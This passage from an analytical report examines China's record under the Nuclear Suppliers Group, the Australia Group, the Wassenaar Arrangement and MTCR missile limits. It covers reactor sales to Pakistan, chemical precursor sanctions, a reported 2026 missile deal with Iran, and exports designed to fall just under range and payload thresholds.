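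Wolf argued for admitting China because its nuclear record had become much better than its record on missiles and chemicals, which accounted for the vast majority of American sanctions on Chinese companies. He thought that making membership depend on those other problems would only end the cooperation on nuclear exports. But Zaborsky reports that John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, and officials at the Pentagon privately opposed letting China in.

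Wolf also predicted that China would not behave like Russia, which had caused difficulties in the group, probably to protect its nuclear sales to India. He said such supply relationships were "not an issue for China". Lantos's prediction proved more accurate than Wolf's.

### The rule that Pakistan does not meet

The group's central rule is that a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept full-scope safeguards before members may sell it reactors, fuel or other listed items. The version of the guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) printed in *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) requires the buyer to have an agreement with the IAEA that puts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, not just on the imported plant.

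Pakistan counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state here even though it has nuclear weapons, because the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Pakistan has never signed the treaty. It lets inspectors into the Chinese-built reactors, but not into the Khushab reactors, which make plutonium for weapons, or the enrichment plant at Kahuta.

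The rule covers a country's other plants because a supplier can help a weapons programme without any material leaving the reactor it sold. Imported fuel can free the buyer's own uranium for weapons, and engineers who train on an inspected reactor can later work on an uninspected one. In Pakistan's case the effect may be small. Sharad Joshi, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites Indian analysts who thought the Chashma reactors would add little to the arsenal, which depends far more on Kahuta, Khushab and Pakistan's stock of uranium. But the rule also reserves most nuclear trade for countries that have given up nuclear weapons, and a sale to Pakistan weakens the incentive to give them up, even if no plutonium from the reactors goes into weapons.

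The rule has two exceptions. A member may supply what is essential for the safe operation of an existing plant. For a country that joined after April 1992, as China did, the rule applies only to agreements drawn up after it joined. Even then, the supplied items must be under safeguards, and the supplier undertakes to "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of the full rule.

### From two reactors to seven

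Nobody disputes that the second exception covers Chashma-1, which China agreed to build in 1991, and Chashma-2, which Pakistan inaugurated in May 2011.

In October 2008 China reportedly agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan. According to The Hindu, its main nuclear company, the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), disclosed a $2.375 billion agreement in 2010 for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, at 340 megawatts (MW) each. The formal contract for Chashma-3 reportedly followed only in February 2013, although Pakistani officials had spoken of work on its foundations two years earlier. Both reactors were running by 2017.

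The next two reactors went to Karachi, a site about which China had made no earlier claim. In 2013 China reportedly promised to build them with a $6.5 billion loan. They were the first exports of the Hualong One, a newer design more than three times as powerful as the Chashma units. Construction began in 2015 and 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Ground-breaking ceremony held for Pakistan's Chashma 5*.

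CNNC and Pakistan agreed in 2017 on a third Hualong One, Chashma-5, and signed a $4.8 billion deal for it in June 2023. Chinese credit covers about 78 per cent of the cost Pakistan's government approved that July, based on figures in World Nuclear News' *Pakistan formalises Chashma 5 approval*. Workers poured the first concrete on 30 December 2024, four days after Pakistan's regulator issued the licence (World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks first concrete for Pakistan unit*).

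| Reactor | Capacity | Agreement or contract | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 | 325 MW | 1991 | 2000 |
| Chashma-2 | About 300 MW | May 2004 | 2011 |
| Chashma-3 | 340 MW | 2008, formal contract 2013 (both reported) | By 2017 |
| Chashma-4 | 340 MW | 2008 (reported) | 2017 |
| Karachi-2 | 1,161 MW | 2013 (reported) | May 2021 |
| Karachi-3 | 1,161 MW | 2013 (reported) | April 2022 |
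| Chashma-5 | 1,200 MW | 2017 and 2023 | Under construction |

The five later reactors add up to about 4,200 MW, more than six times the capacity of the first two.

### Does an earlier agreement cover them?

China's foreign ministry said on 21 September 2010 that Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, made the year before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It also stressed that the reactors would be under IAEA safeguards and were for peaceful use. China had used a similar grandfathering argument for missile contracts a decade earlier.

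The wording of the guidelines gives China's case some support. The exception for late joiners refers to "agreements", sets no time limit, and does not require an agreement to name each reactor. *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship*, in the World Politics Review, traces cooperation at Chashma back to a 1985 accord.

The United States answers that only the first two reactors are consistent with China's commitments, a position the Congressional Research Service still reported in May 2026. Its best evidence is what China told the other members when it joined. Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, told the Senate that China had disclosed which cooperation it meant to continue, including lifetime support and fuel for Chashma-1 and Chashma-2, and that Washington knew of no plans for more reactors (quoted in a Carnegie Endowment commentary, 2011). In *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan,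 and the NSG*, the nuclear-trade specialist Mark Hibbs (2011) reports hearing from people who were present that China had gone further and said it had no intention of selling more reactors.

Joshi cites a leaked American cable from 2006 in which a Chinese foreign ministry official reportedly called talk of two new reactors baseless and said that China would respect its obligations as a member of the group. Joshi also says that China and Pakistan had been trying to arrange more reactors for several years before 2005. This makes it more believable that the deal originated in the 2003 agreement, but China's silence about that agreement in 2004 is then harder to excuse.

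The American reading is much stronger. If a general agreement to cooperate could exempt any reactor China later decided to sell, the exception would never expire, and listing the exempt exports in 2004 would have had little point. China's argument is weakest for Karachi and Chashma-5, which involve another site or a design that China had not yet developed in 2003. Still, the members admitted China based on a disclosure whose text they did not publish, and as of ten days before the decision, the State Department had not asked for the contract.

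### What the group did about it

At the group's 2010 meeting in Christchurch, several members, including the United States, asked China to explain the reactors. Chinese officials replied only that all their exports would follow the guidelines. Hibbs reports that the other 45 members had no common response. In March 2011 the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the reactors without an objection, and the public statement from the group's next meeting, that June, did not mention the reactors.

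China never asked for an exemption, which would have needed consensus. In July 2010 a State Department official, Vann Van Diepen, told Congress that the United States would oppose one, according to The Washington Times (2010). In 2013 another official said that members had discussed the matter at several meetings and that the United States "remain[ed] concerned" (The Washington Times, 2013).

Members can do little else under the guidelines. Suppliers are supposed to consult one another about suspected violations, but that procedure mainly concerns a buyer that tests a weapon or breaks its safeguards. Washington could have applied more pressure alone, but Joshi thinks it wanted Pakistan's help against the Taliban and China's support for sanctions on Iran. American courts did punish companies that shipped American protective coatings to Chashma-2, the reactor everyone agreed was exempt, without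 the required licences.

Hibbs called the result a drift towards "don't-ask-don't-tell". He and two Carnegie colleagues proposed that the group set criteria for supplying reactors to countries without full-scope safeguards, so that China and Pakistan would have to offer something in return. The members did not take this up for Pakistan.

### What improved, and when

China's nuclear exports are nevertheless far less dangerous than they once were. In 1982, according to A. Q. Khan, who later headed Pakistan's weapons programme, China gave Pakistan 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, and the blueprint of a weapon that China had tested. The Congressional Research Service cites US government reports that the Chinese government has since ended its direct involvement in such transfers.

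Most of that change came before 2004. China joined the NPT in 1992 and promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that were not under safeguards. In 1997 it issued nuclear export controls and promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. In June 1998 it added controls on dual-use nuclear goods.

Wolf told the committee that when Chinese officials said writing a dual-use list would take too long, the American negotiator Dick Stratford pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list already existed in Chinese. The officials replied that they could not slavishly copy other people's work. Wolf said the list they published the following spring matched the group's, including the indentation.

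The prospect of American nuclear exports gave China a concrete reason to do all this. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress barred exports under it until the President certified that China's conduct had improved, which President Clinton did in January 1998. The satellite launches offered in return for missile restraint were a similar inducement, but the nuclear bargain lasted longer, and the two governments renewed their agreement in 2015.

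Membership itself has had smaller effects. For example, China says it routinely updates its nuclear control lists. In 2011 the members also agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants, which can make material for bombs, to countries outside the NPT. China did not block that rule, though it could have. The rule protects against a sale to Pakistan that would be far more dangerous than the sale of a power reactor.

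It is harder to credit membership with restraining private trade. Kan reports that a company in Dalian supplied Iran's nuclear programme with graphite, tungsten powder and special steels in 2007. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to a company in China for contributing to Pakistan's uninspected nuclear activities. On this evidence, China's government became more careful with the most dangerous nuclear exports before it joined the group, and membership did not stop it from selling reactors to its ally Pakistan.

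### India's exemption and India's application

The United States favoured a friendly country before China did. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India, which, like Pakistan, had tested nuclear weapons, stayed outside the NPT and kept some facilities closed to inspectors. China and some other members raised misgivings during the talks, according to The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal*. But China let the exemption pass, saying it favoured "non-discrimination", which would have meant similar treatment for Pakistan.

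The reported agreement on Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 came the following month. Joshi writes that Pakistan had wanted to conclude it in 2006, but China preferred to wait to see whether India's deal went through. Chinese officials later cited the Indian case to defend their own.

The United States asked the group's members to exempt India and they agreed, while China relied on its own reading of an old agreement to supply Pakistan. This difference in procedure matters because a supplier group cannot work if each member decides privately what the rules exempt. But China had no realistic chance of winning the same exemption for Pakistan, and India's had already damaged the principle that only countries under full-scope safeguards could buy reactors.

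India applied for full membership in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. When the members met in Seoul that June, China insisted that new members must first join the NPT, and the group did not admit India. Other governments had doubts too. Hibbs had written in 2011 that more members would resist India's membership than had resisted its exemption.

China applied the NPT more strictly to India's bid for membership in the group than to its own reactor sales to Pakistan. The Arms Control Association found that the Chashma-3 deal contradicted the final document of the 2010 NPT conference, which calls on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons (domain-b's *China violated NPT by supplying N-reactors to Pakistan*). China also had a strategic reason to be cautious about admitting India, which as a member could have blocked Pakistan's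 application indefinitely. The group's consensus rule let China keep India out but gave other members no way to stop a reactor sale.

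## Chemicals and conventional arms: outside the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

China never gave the Australia Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement the kind of public promise it gave about missiles, so there are fewer commitments to judge it against. Its record on chemicals is easier to judge than its record on conventional arms, because it has joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and has copied much of the Australia Group's list into its own law. On conventional arms, it has accepted few international limits beyond United Nations embargoes. The most recent test of its conduct in that area is a reported sale of shoulder-fired missiles to Iran in 2026.

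### The treaty and the group

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, forbids its parties to make chemical weapons or help anyone else make them. China has been a party from the start. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Parties may trade most of these chemicals with one another for peaceful purposes, but the treaty limits what they may sell to countries that have not joined.

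The Australia Group's members control more than the chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes five common lists, which cover precursor chemicals, chemical production equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Some of the precursors, such as hydrogen fluoride and sodium cyanide, are not on the convention's schedules, and industry uses both in large quantities. Members also require licences for sales to countries that have joined the convention.

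China objected that the Chemical Weapons Convention should govern chemical trade and that the Australia Group, as a private body, had no right to add rules. The argument rests on article XI, which bars parties from keeping restrictions on peaceful chemical trade that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". Non-aligned states made the same case during the treaty negotiations. The group's members answered that their controls served the treaty's purpose, and they promise in their guidelines not to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons.

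China and the Australia Group differ on how to handle exports to a country like Iran, which ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 1997. Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell an Iranian ink maker thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The treaty allows this trade between two of its parties, provided the chemical goes into ink. An Australia Group member considering the same sale would have to decide whether it believed the ink maker, and would tell the other members if it refused. China's position leaves it to the treaty's inspectors to resolve any doubt. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site at short notice, but no government has ever done so, not even the United States, which accused Iran for years of keeping a chemical weapons programme.

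The wording of article XI favours the group, because the article rules out only restrictions that conflict with the treaty. Licensing is an obvious way for a government to avoid helping a weapons programme by accident. China's objection has more force against refusals that have little to do with weapons. Outsiders cannot tell how common those are, because members tell each other about their refusals in strict confidence.

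### The search of the Yinhe

In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying two chemical weapons precursors, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. China investigated and denied the claim. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, and Washington urged Gulf governments not to let it dock, so it waited at sea for weeks.

China eventually agreed to a search at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials inspected the containers with advice from American specialists, and on 4 September they reported that neither chemical was on board. The United States refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

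The United States' information was wrong, but even if the chemicals had been on the ship, selling them would have broken no rule that bound China, because the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force and China had never accepted the Australia Group's list. The United States was in effect enforcing a supplier group's rules against a ship from a country outside the group.

The timing made this worse, because on 24 August, while the ship was still in dispute, Washington imposed the sanctions over M-11 missile components for Pakistan. Those sanctions also rested on secret intelligence, which seems to have been largely right. But Chinese officials now had a well-documented false accusation to cite whenever the Americans accused China again. That mistake is also a reason for caution about later charges that nobody has checked by physical inspection.

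### The sellers of precursors and equipment

On 21 May 1997, three weeks after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies, a Hong Kong company and five Chinese citizens for knowingly contributing to Iran's chemical weapons programme. The companies were Nanjing Chemical Industries Group, Jiangsu Yongli Chemical Engineering and Technology Import/Export Corporation, and Cheong Yee of Hong Kong. American officials said the companies had sold precursors, production equipment and technology, and that there was no evidence the Chinese government was involved.

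The penalties, imposed under a 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons, barred the offenders from the American market and from US government contracts for at least a year. In later cases the US mostly used the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000, which lets the President penalise foreigners who supply Iran with goods on the control lists of the supplier regimes, including the Australia Group's. As with missiles, an American statute let the US penalise companies in countries outside the group for supplying goods on the group's informal list.

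The United States sanctioned several parties repeatedly. It sanctioned Jiangsu Yongli in 2001 and 2002. Chen Qingchang, usually called Q. C. Chen in the American notices, was one of the five citizens sanctioned in 1997, and the United States sanctioned him again in 2002 and 2004. It also penalized Zibo Chemet, a maker of chemical equipment, several times between 2002 and 2005. These are the chemical counterparts of the "serial proliferators" DeSutter complained about in 2006.

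It is hard to tell how much the repeat cases prove, because the later notices rarely name the goods. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a sale needed a Chinese licence or how the buyer used the goods. Glass-lined reactors and corrosion-resistant pumps are also ordinary equipment for a pesticide factory. Still, the same few sellers kept doing business with Iran after the United States publicly named them, and China is not known to have punished any of them. The sanctions did little harm to a private trader like Chen, who had no important sales to American customers.

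### A list copied in stages

China's chemical controls grew closer to the Australia Group's while China was still criticising the group. In December 1995 it issued regulations on the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. In June 1998, the month of Clinton's visit to Beijing, it added ten precursors that the Australia Group controlled but the convention did not. In October 2002, shortly before President Jiang Zemin met President Bush in Texas, it added ten more, along with production equipment and technology, and issued separate regulations on dual-use biological agents and equipment.

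The government thus adopted much of what it had called unnecessary. It licensed chemicals outside the treaty's schedules, which it would not have needed to do if it believed the treaty alone should govern chemical trade. Huang found in 2012 that China's controls largely matched the Australia Group's chemical lists. This is the closest match between China and any of the three regimes it has not joined.

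A copied list goes out of date, however, because members keep changing the original. In 2023 they added dipropylamine to the precursors and adjusted the entry on toxic gas monitors, as Brockmann and Héau record. China can choose whether to adopt such changes, as it can with changes to the MTCR Annex.

### Why China is still outside the Australia Group

The group's entry procedure helps explain why it is hard to say whether China "applied". According to Brockmann, a government first sends the chair an expression of interest, which the chair circulates to the members. They then decide whether to open formal proceedings, and a single objection can end the process. The chair asks for a full application, with details of the country's laws and licensing, only if the members agree. The first step is meant to spare governments from preparing applications that the members are not ready to consider.

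Bromley and Maletta say that China applied to all three regimes during the 2000s. Chinese white papers, dates and records of talks support this for the MTCR. Nothing comparable is public for the Australia Group, and the "application" may have been only a first approach that the members did not take up. This would fit with how the Chinese foreign ministry habitually describes only "contacts" with the group.

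On paper, China meets several of the Australia Group's membership criteria. It has joined both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions, and it makes and exports the controlled goods. But a member must also adopt the group's guidelines, control everything on the common lists, notify other members of refusals and enforce its laws. The repeated American sanctions made it hard to argue that China met the enforcement requirement. Applicants must also agree to participate in a way that strengthens the group, and members could reasonably have asked how a government that thought the group incompatible with the Chemical Weapons Convention would do that.

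China could become an adherent to the Australia Group without anyone's permission. Since 2014 any government has been able to do so by notifying the chair that it will follow the group's guidelines and lists, and members neither vote on the declaration nor verify it. Only Kazakhstan has done so. Brockmann suggests that other governments see adherence as second-class membership, and the group offers adherents little beyond briefings, some extra information and help with implementation. Singapore and the Philippines have also adopted the lists without declaring adherence, so China's position is less unusual than it looks.

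The Australia Group and China have remained in contact at a low level. In 2012–13 the group sent outreach missions to several countries, including China, Pakistan and Malaysia. India, which in 2018 became the most recent state to join, could now block China's admission to the group, as it could in the MTCR.

### The "peaceful uses" resolutions

In December 2021 China took its complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted China's resolution on "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". The Assembly passed further resolutions with the same title in 2022 and 2024.

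The 2021 resolution expresses concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. It urges governments, without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations, to promote trade and cooperation for peaceful purposes and not to maintain restrictions incompatible with those obligations. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Its central wording is close to that of article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and China had extended an argument about chemicals to all sensitive technology.

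These General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so no regime has to change its list or admit a new member because of them. But China gained a regular debate on export controls in a body where every country has a vote and the regimes' members are a minority. Brockmann notes that many governments read the resolutions as accusing those members of denying others their right to technology.

The first resolution passed although fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for it. All 42 countries in the Australia Group voted against the three resolutions or abstained. Argentina abstained twice and then voted against in 2024. India abstained every time, which fits its history as a target of such controls for decades and its current membership of three of the regimes. Kazakhstan, the Australia Group's only adherent, voted for all three, so a government can evidently apply the group's rules and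 still agree with China's complaint about them.

Brockmann attributes much of the support to older grievances, including unilateral sanctions and particular refused licences, which poorer countries tend to group together as "export controls", so the supporters were not necessarily endorsing China's view of the regimes. The resolutions also stem partly from the rivalry between China and the United States over technology. China is an awkward champion for the cause because, since 2023, it has itself restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite, which foreign factories need for peaceful products.

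### Wassenaar and the embargo on China

China has a historical reason to distrust the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement's Cold War predecessor, COCOM, restricted sales to China as well as to the Soviet bloc. During the Korean War, COCOM's members set up a separate China committee, with a longer list of banned goods than the one for the Soviet Union, and they kept the longer list until Britain abandoned it in 1957. In the 1980s, when the West saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, COCOM relaxed its rules for China considerably. The relaxation stopped after the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

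COCOM closed in March 1994. Russia, its old main target, was a founding member of the arrangement that replaced it. China was not.

In return for a place in the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia promised the United States in June 1995 that it would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would complete the existing ones by the end of 1999. In late 2000 it told Washington that it no longer considered itself bound by the promise. It remained a member of the arrangement, where removing a member would require the consent of every member, including the one being removed.

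When deciding whether to admit a country, Wassenaar's members consider whether it produces or exports arms or related industrial equipment, whether it uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference, whether its export controls are fully effective, and whether it follows the other regimes and the main non-proliferation treaties. The last criterion works against China, because each regime that excludes it gives the others a reason to do the same. Wassenaar also presents its own difficulty, because its members exchange information on arms transfers. If China had joined, the United States and the European Union would have been discussing their weapons exports with a country they have had under arms embargoes since 1989.

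China opened a dialogue with the Wassenaar Arrangement in Vienna in 2004, the same year as its talks with the MTCR. Further rounds followed, but China did not become a member. Beyond SIPRI's statement, there is again little evidence that China formally applied. The arrangement has admitted no new members since India joined in 2017.

#### What China controls

China's control lists largely match the Wassenaar list on weapons but cover only some of the dual-use goods on it. The unified list of 2024 did not fill the gaps, although its layout is much like that of the European Union's list, which incorporates the Wassenaar list. In recent years China has also added items that are not on the Wassenaar list, such as gallium and germanium metal, which it controls largely because it dominates their supply.

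Hong Kong is a separate customs territory and, unlike the mainland, bases its licensing list on all four regimes. A machine tool can therefore need a licence to leave Hong Kong but not to leave Shenzhen, just across the border. Hong Kong companies act as middlemen in many of the sales that the US government complains about, including the one reported in 2026.

### Shoulder-fired missiles for Iran

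On 29 July 2026, five months into the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Reuters reported that Iran would receive a first shipment of Chinese shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles within weeks. AsiaOne's *Iran to get Chinese shoulder-launched missile systems in weeks, sources say* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who described a signed contract, worth $60 million to $70 million, for 300 to 400 systems, including the QW-12 and FN-16. A Hong Kong company, Zhongqing Baoshang International Investment, was the intermediary between Iran and the Chinese supplier. The missiles were to be flown from Urumqi in western China and reach Iran through Pakistan.

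China's foreign ministry called the report "completely groundless", and Pakistan's military denied its alleged role in the deal. The report's sources warned that quantities and delivery dates could change. A European security official knew of several contracts under discussion, while a security official in the Middle East knew that Iran wanted the missiles but did not know of a signed deal. Together, these accounts make it likely that Iran was negotiating for Chinese missiles, but they are weaker evidence that a contract was completed and no evidence that missiles were delivered.

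China had reportedly promised not to make such a sale. President Donald Trump wrote that Xi Jinping had told him in Beijing that China would not "under any circumstances, give or sell Weapons" to Iran, including through Chinese companies, according to Ynet's *China reportedly plans to send Iran hundreds of missiles despite Trump warning* (2026). Only the American side has described the promise in those terms. Baker's 1991 announcement of what China "intended" to do about missiles had the same weakness, and the two governments spent years arguing over what it covered.

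#### What Wassenaar's guidance would require

Wassenaar's members agreed special rules for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles in 2000 and tightened them in 2003, a year after terrorists in Kenya fired two at an Israeli airliner and missed. A member may sell the missiles only to a government or its authorised agent. Senior officials must approve each sale, after considering whether the buyer might lose the missiles or pass them on. The buyer must store missiles and firing mechanisms separately and get the seller's consent before any transfer. Members may not use private brokers unless a government has specifically authorised them.

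These rules do not forbid a sale to Iran as such, because Iran's armed forces are a government buyer. The most likely breaches involve the Hong Kong intermediary and the risk of diversion. The intermediary would need an authorisation, and none has been reported. A conscientious official would also find it hard to dismiss the risk of diversion, because Iran has supplied many weapons to armed groups in Yemen, Lebanon and Iraq.

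China is not bound by the guidance, but it has made a similar commitment. In 2003 the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, including China's, agreed to adopt strict export controls on shoulder-fired missiles, regulate brokering and ban transfers to non-state buyers. Like the guidance, that commitment is political and does not rule out a sale to the Iranian government.

The strictest rule is UN Security Council resolution 1929 of 2010, which bars the supply of major conventional weapons to Iran. The State Department says that this includes shoulder-fired missiles, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US imposes sanctions on networks buying anti-aircraft missiles for Iran*. The resolution's text supports this reading, because it uses the definitions of the UN's arms register, which has included shoulder-fired missiles since 2003, though not larger ground-to-air systems. The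 resolution lapsed under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and Britain, France and Germany triggered its return in September 2025, but China and Russia hold that the three had no right to do so. On that view, China could sell the missiles without breaking an embargo, though its outright denial of the deal suggests that it does not want to defend one.

#### What has come out since

The United States had already acted against a different supply route. On 10 June it sanctioned Armory Alliance, a company in Belarus that it described as a middleman between China and Iran for large numbers of the missiles. On 4 November it added the company's chief executive, an associate in Russia and a Nigerian firm, Vanguard Tactical Supply. NEWSru.co.il's *США ввели новые санкции против международной сети, закупавшей китайские ракеты для Ирана* (2026) reports the State Department's account that the network tried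 to buy hundreds of Chinese systems and that the Nigerian firm helped by giving false information about who would receive them.

On 29 September, the US Treasury sanctioned Seyyed Asghar Alizadeh Tabatabai, a Beijing-based representative of Iran's defence ministry. The Treasury accused him of coordinating purchases of finished weapons systems as well as dual-use components (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*).

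These measures support the claim that Iran was trying to buy complete Chinese weapons. They do not confirm the contract Reuters described, which involved another intermediary, or show whether any missiles arrived or what the Chinese government knew. Any maker of such missiles needs state approval to export them, so Beijing would almost certainly have known about an open sale of several hundred to Iran. But if the paperwork named a buyer in Nigeria, officials might have thought they were approving a sale to Nigeria. The Wassenaar rules on brokers and official buyers are meant to prevent this kind of fraud, which a call to the Nigerian defence ministry would expose.

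If press reports are right, membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement has not stopped Russia, a founding member, from supplying Iran with the same kind of weapon that China is accused of supplying. The *Financial Times* has reported that Russia sold Iran shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missiles, and in November it described a further order for 90 launchers for guided missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US sanctions three over Iran air defenses*.

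### The Russian veto and the controls agreed around it

Wassenaar's experts examine proposed changes to the lists during the year, and the members adopt the agreed ones at a meeting in December. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has had a strong reason to veto new entries, because they make it harder for Russian industry to buy advanced equipment even from countries that have not imposed sanctions.

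Brockmann and Héau found that all four regimes still made at least limited changes to their control lists in 2023, but they describe a deep divide between Russia and most other members. The MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not even agree on a public statement in 2022 or 2023. The Australia Group, the only one of the four without Russia, has been the most consistent at agreeing new controls. Even with its like-minded membership, though, Brockmann finds no major reform there in ten years.

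Governments first bypassed the blockage on a large scale with semiconductor controls, which began as an American decision. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. American toolmakers stood to lose business to Dutch and Japanese rivals, which supply some machines that no American company makes. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls followed in September. Neither country's rules named China, although it was the most important customer they affected.

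Export controls on quantum computers worked more like a regime. In 2023 and 2024 Spain, France, Britain, Canada and others added almost identical entries to their national control lists, covering machines with 34 or more working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, if their error rates were low enough. These governments must have coordinated to arrive at the same number, though they had not agreed on it in any public forum. The United States issued matching controls in September 2024, together with some on chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for many sales to countries with equivalent rules. A year later the European Union added items that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar to its common list.

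This procedure keeps some of a regime's benefits. Companies in the participating countries face similar rules, the American licence exemption rewards governments that join, and Russia cannot veto the controls. But the procedure has no published membership or guidelines, and no regular meeting at which an outsider can ask what the controls are for. Brockmann warns that as such arrangements multiply, governments will have fewer staff and less political attention for the regimes themselves.

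The change makes an old Chinese complaint more convincing. The Australia Group could answer it by pointing to the chemical attacks of the Iran–Iraq War and to a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The chip controls aren't based on a treaty, and Washington has said openly that it wants to slow China's progress in advanced computing for military reasons. China has also lost little influence over these controls by being outside Wassenaar, since the governments concerned were prepared to agree on them without a member that could veto Wassenaar decisions.

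## Missiles and drones sold within or near the limits

Since 1994, most of the complete missiles China is known to have exported have fallen just short of the limits in its pledges, a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range. Most of the armed drones it has sold can fly much further than 300 km but carry less than 500 kg. Because these limits are numerical, China has been able to export a great deal without breaking its word. Saudi Arabia may be the exception, because China has probably helped it make ballistic missiles whose range and payload are not publicly known.

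### Missiles built around two numbers

Bondaz and colleagues list nine Chinese missiles offered to foreign buyers. The table shows the four newer ones with a known or reported customer.

| Missile | Advertised range | Warhead | Buyer | Category I? | Category II? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B611 | 150 km | 480 kg | Turkey, which helped develop it | No | Not as advertised |
| BP-12A | 280 km | 480 kg | Qatar, seen in 2017 | No | Probably, with a lighter warhead |
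| M-20 | 280 km | 480 kg | Ethiopia | No | Probably, with a lighter warhead |
| SY-400 | 400 km, or 200 km in other accounts | 200 kg | Myanmar, reported in 2020 | No | Yes, if it flies 400 km |

Qatar's purchase was secret until December 2017, when two launch vehicles appeared at a parade rehearsal in Doha. *Qatar Displays Chinese Missile* (Senear, 2018) reports that they seemed to be set up for the BP-12A and concludes that the sale did not appear to violate the MTCR. The same vehicle can carry either two BP-12As or eight SY-400s (CSIS, *Qatar Unveils SY-400 in Military Parade*), so Qatar may have both.

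In September 2021, Bondaz and colleagues found no sign that China had sold the M-20. That same month, Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), who track military equipment through photographs, identified Ethiopia as an operator.

#### Does the M-20 pass the test?

The M-11 had an 800 kg warhead, so fitting a lighter one extended its range past the Category I threshold. A missile advertised with a 480 kg warhead cannot cross the threshold this way, because raising the warhead to 500 kg shortens its range.

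CSIS's *DF-12 / M20* gives the M-20 a launch weight of 4,010 kg, which allows a rough check with the rocket equation and exhaust speed used earlier. To fly 280 km, the missile must reach about 1,657 metres per second, so its weight without propellant is about:

4,010 kg / e^(1,657 / 1,500) ≈ 1,330 kg

The same missile would fly about 275 km with a 500 kg payload, which keeps it out of Category I, and just over 300 km with 400 kg, which puts it in Category II. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) tells governments to consider this trade-off between payload and range for complete missiles in both categories. Mitzer and Oliemans give the M-20's warhead as 400 kg and its range as at least 280 km.

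All this assumes that the advertised range is accurate. CSIS says that the DF-12, the version built for China's own forces, may fly more than 420 km. By the same arithmetic, the export version, the M-20, could go that far only with a warhead of less than 100 kg. If the CSIS estimate is right, either the DF-12 has a better motor or more propellant, or the M-20 can fly much farther than advertised. In the second case the M-20 would be a Category I missile, because the MTCR counts the greatest range the design allows with a full load of propellant, regardless of any limit set in the guidance software.

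#### The SY-400 and the "guided rocket" argument

The SY-400's warhead is much too light for Category I. Bondaz and colleagues give its range as 400 km, which would make it a Category II missile. CSIS gives 200 km, which would put it below both categories as advertised.

Defence Blog's *Myanmar looks to buy Chinese SY-400 ballistic missile systems* reports that a Chinese official said the SY-400 was exempt from the 300 km limit because it was a guided artillery rocket. A 2018 article on a Chinese news site similarly urged China to export guided rockets to get round the limits legally. This argument fails under the MTCR's rules because the Annex covers every complete rocket system, whatever the seller calls it.

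China needs the argument less than its advocates think, because neither its pledges nor its 2002 missile list covers missiles with a warhead as light as the SY-400's. An MTCR member selling Myanmar an SY-400 with a 400 km range would have to consider how the sale might help Myanmar's missile programme, while China could approve it under its general arms export rules. The reported sale to Myanmar is less certain than those to Qatar and Ethiopia, and few of its details are public.

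### Compliance or evasion?

The case for calling these sales evasion starts with how the limits were chosen. Richard Speier's history of the MTCR negotiations, which CSIS quotes, traces the payload figure to a staff member at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, who estimated that the lightest nuclear payload proliferators were likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The range figure came from the map of Korea, the smallest theatre in which the planners expected such missiles to appear. A 480 kg warhead falls within the original payload estimate, so being 20 kg under the 500 kg limit makes almost no technical difference, though it matters legally.

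A buyer can also learn from a permitted sale how to build a larger missile. China and Turkey developed the B611 together over about ten years, and the Turkish company Roketsan produced its own version, the Yildirim. Bondaz and colleagues say Turkey has since developed the design well beyond the MTCR's limits. Turkey is an MTCR member, and the regime does not forbid members from building such missiles for themselves, so nobody clearly broke a rule.

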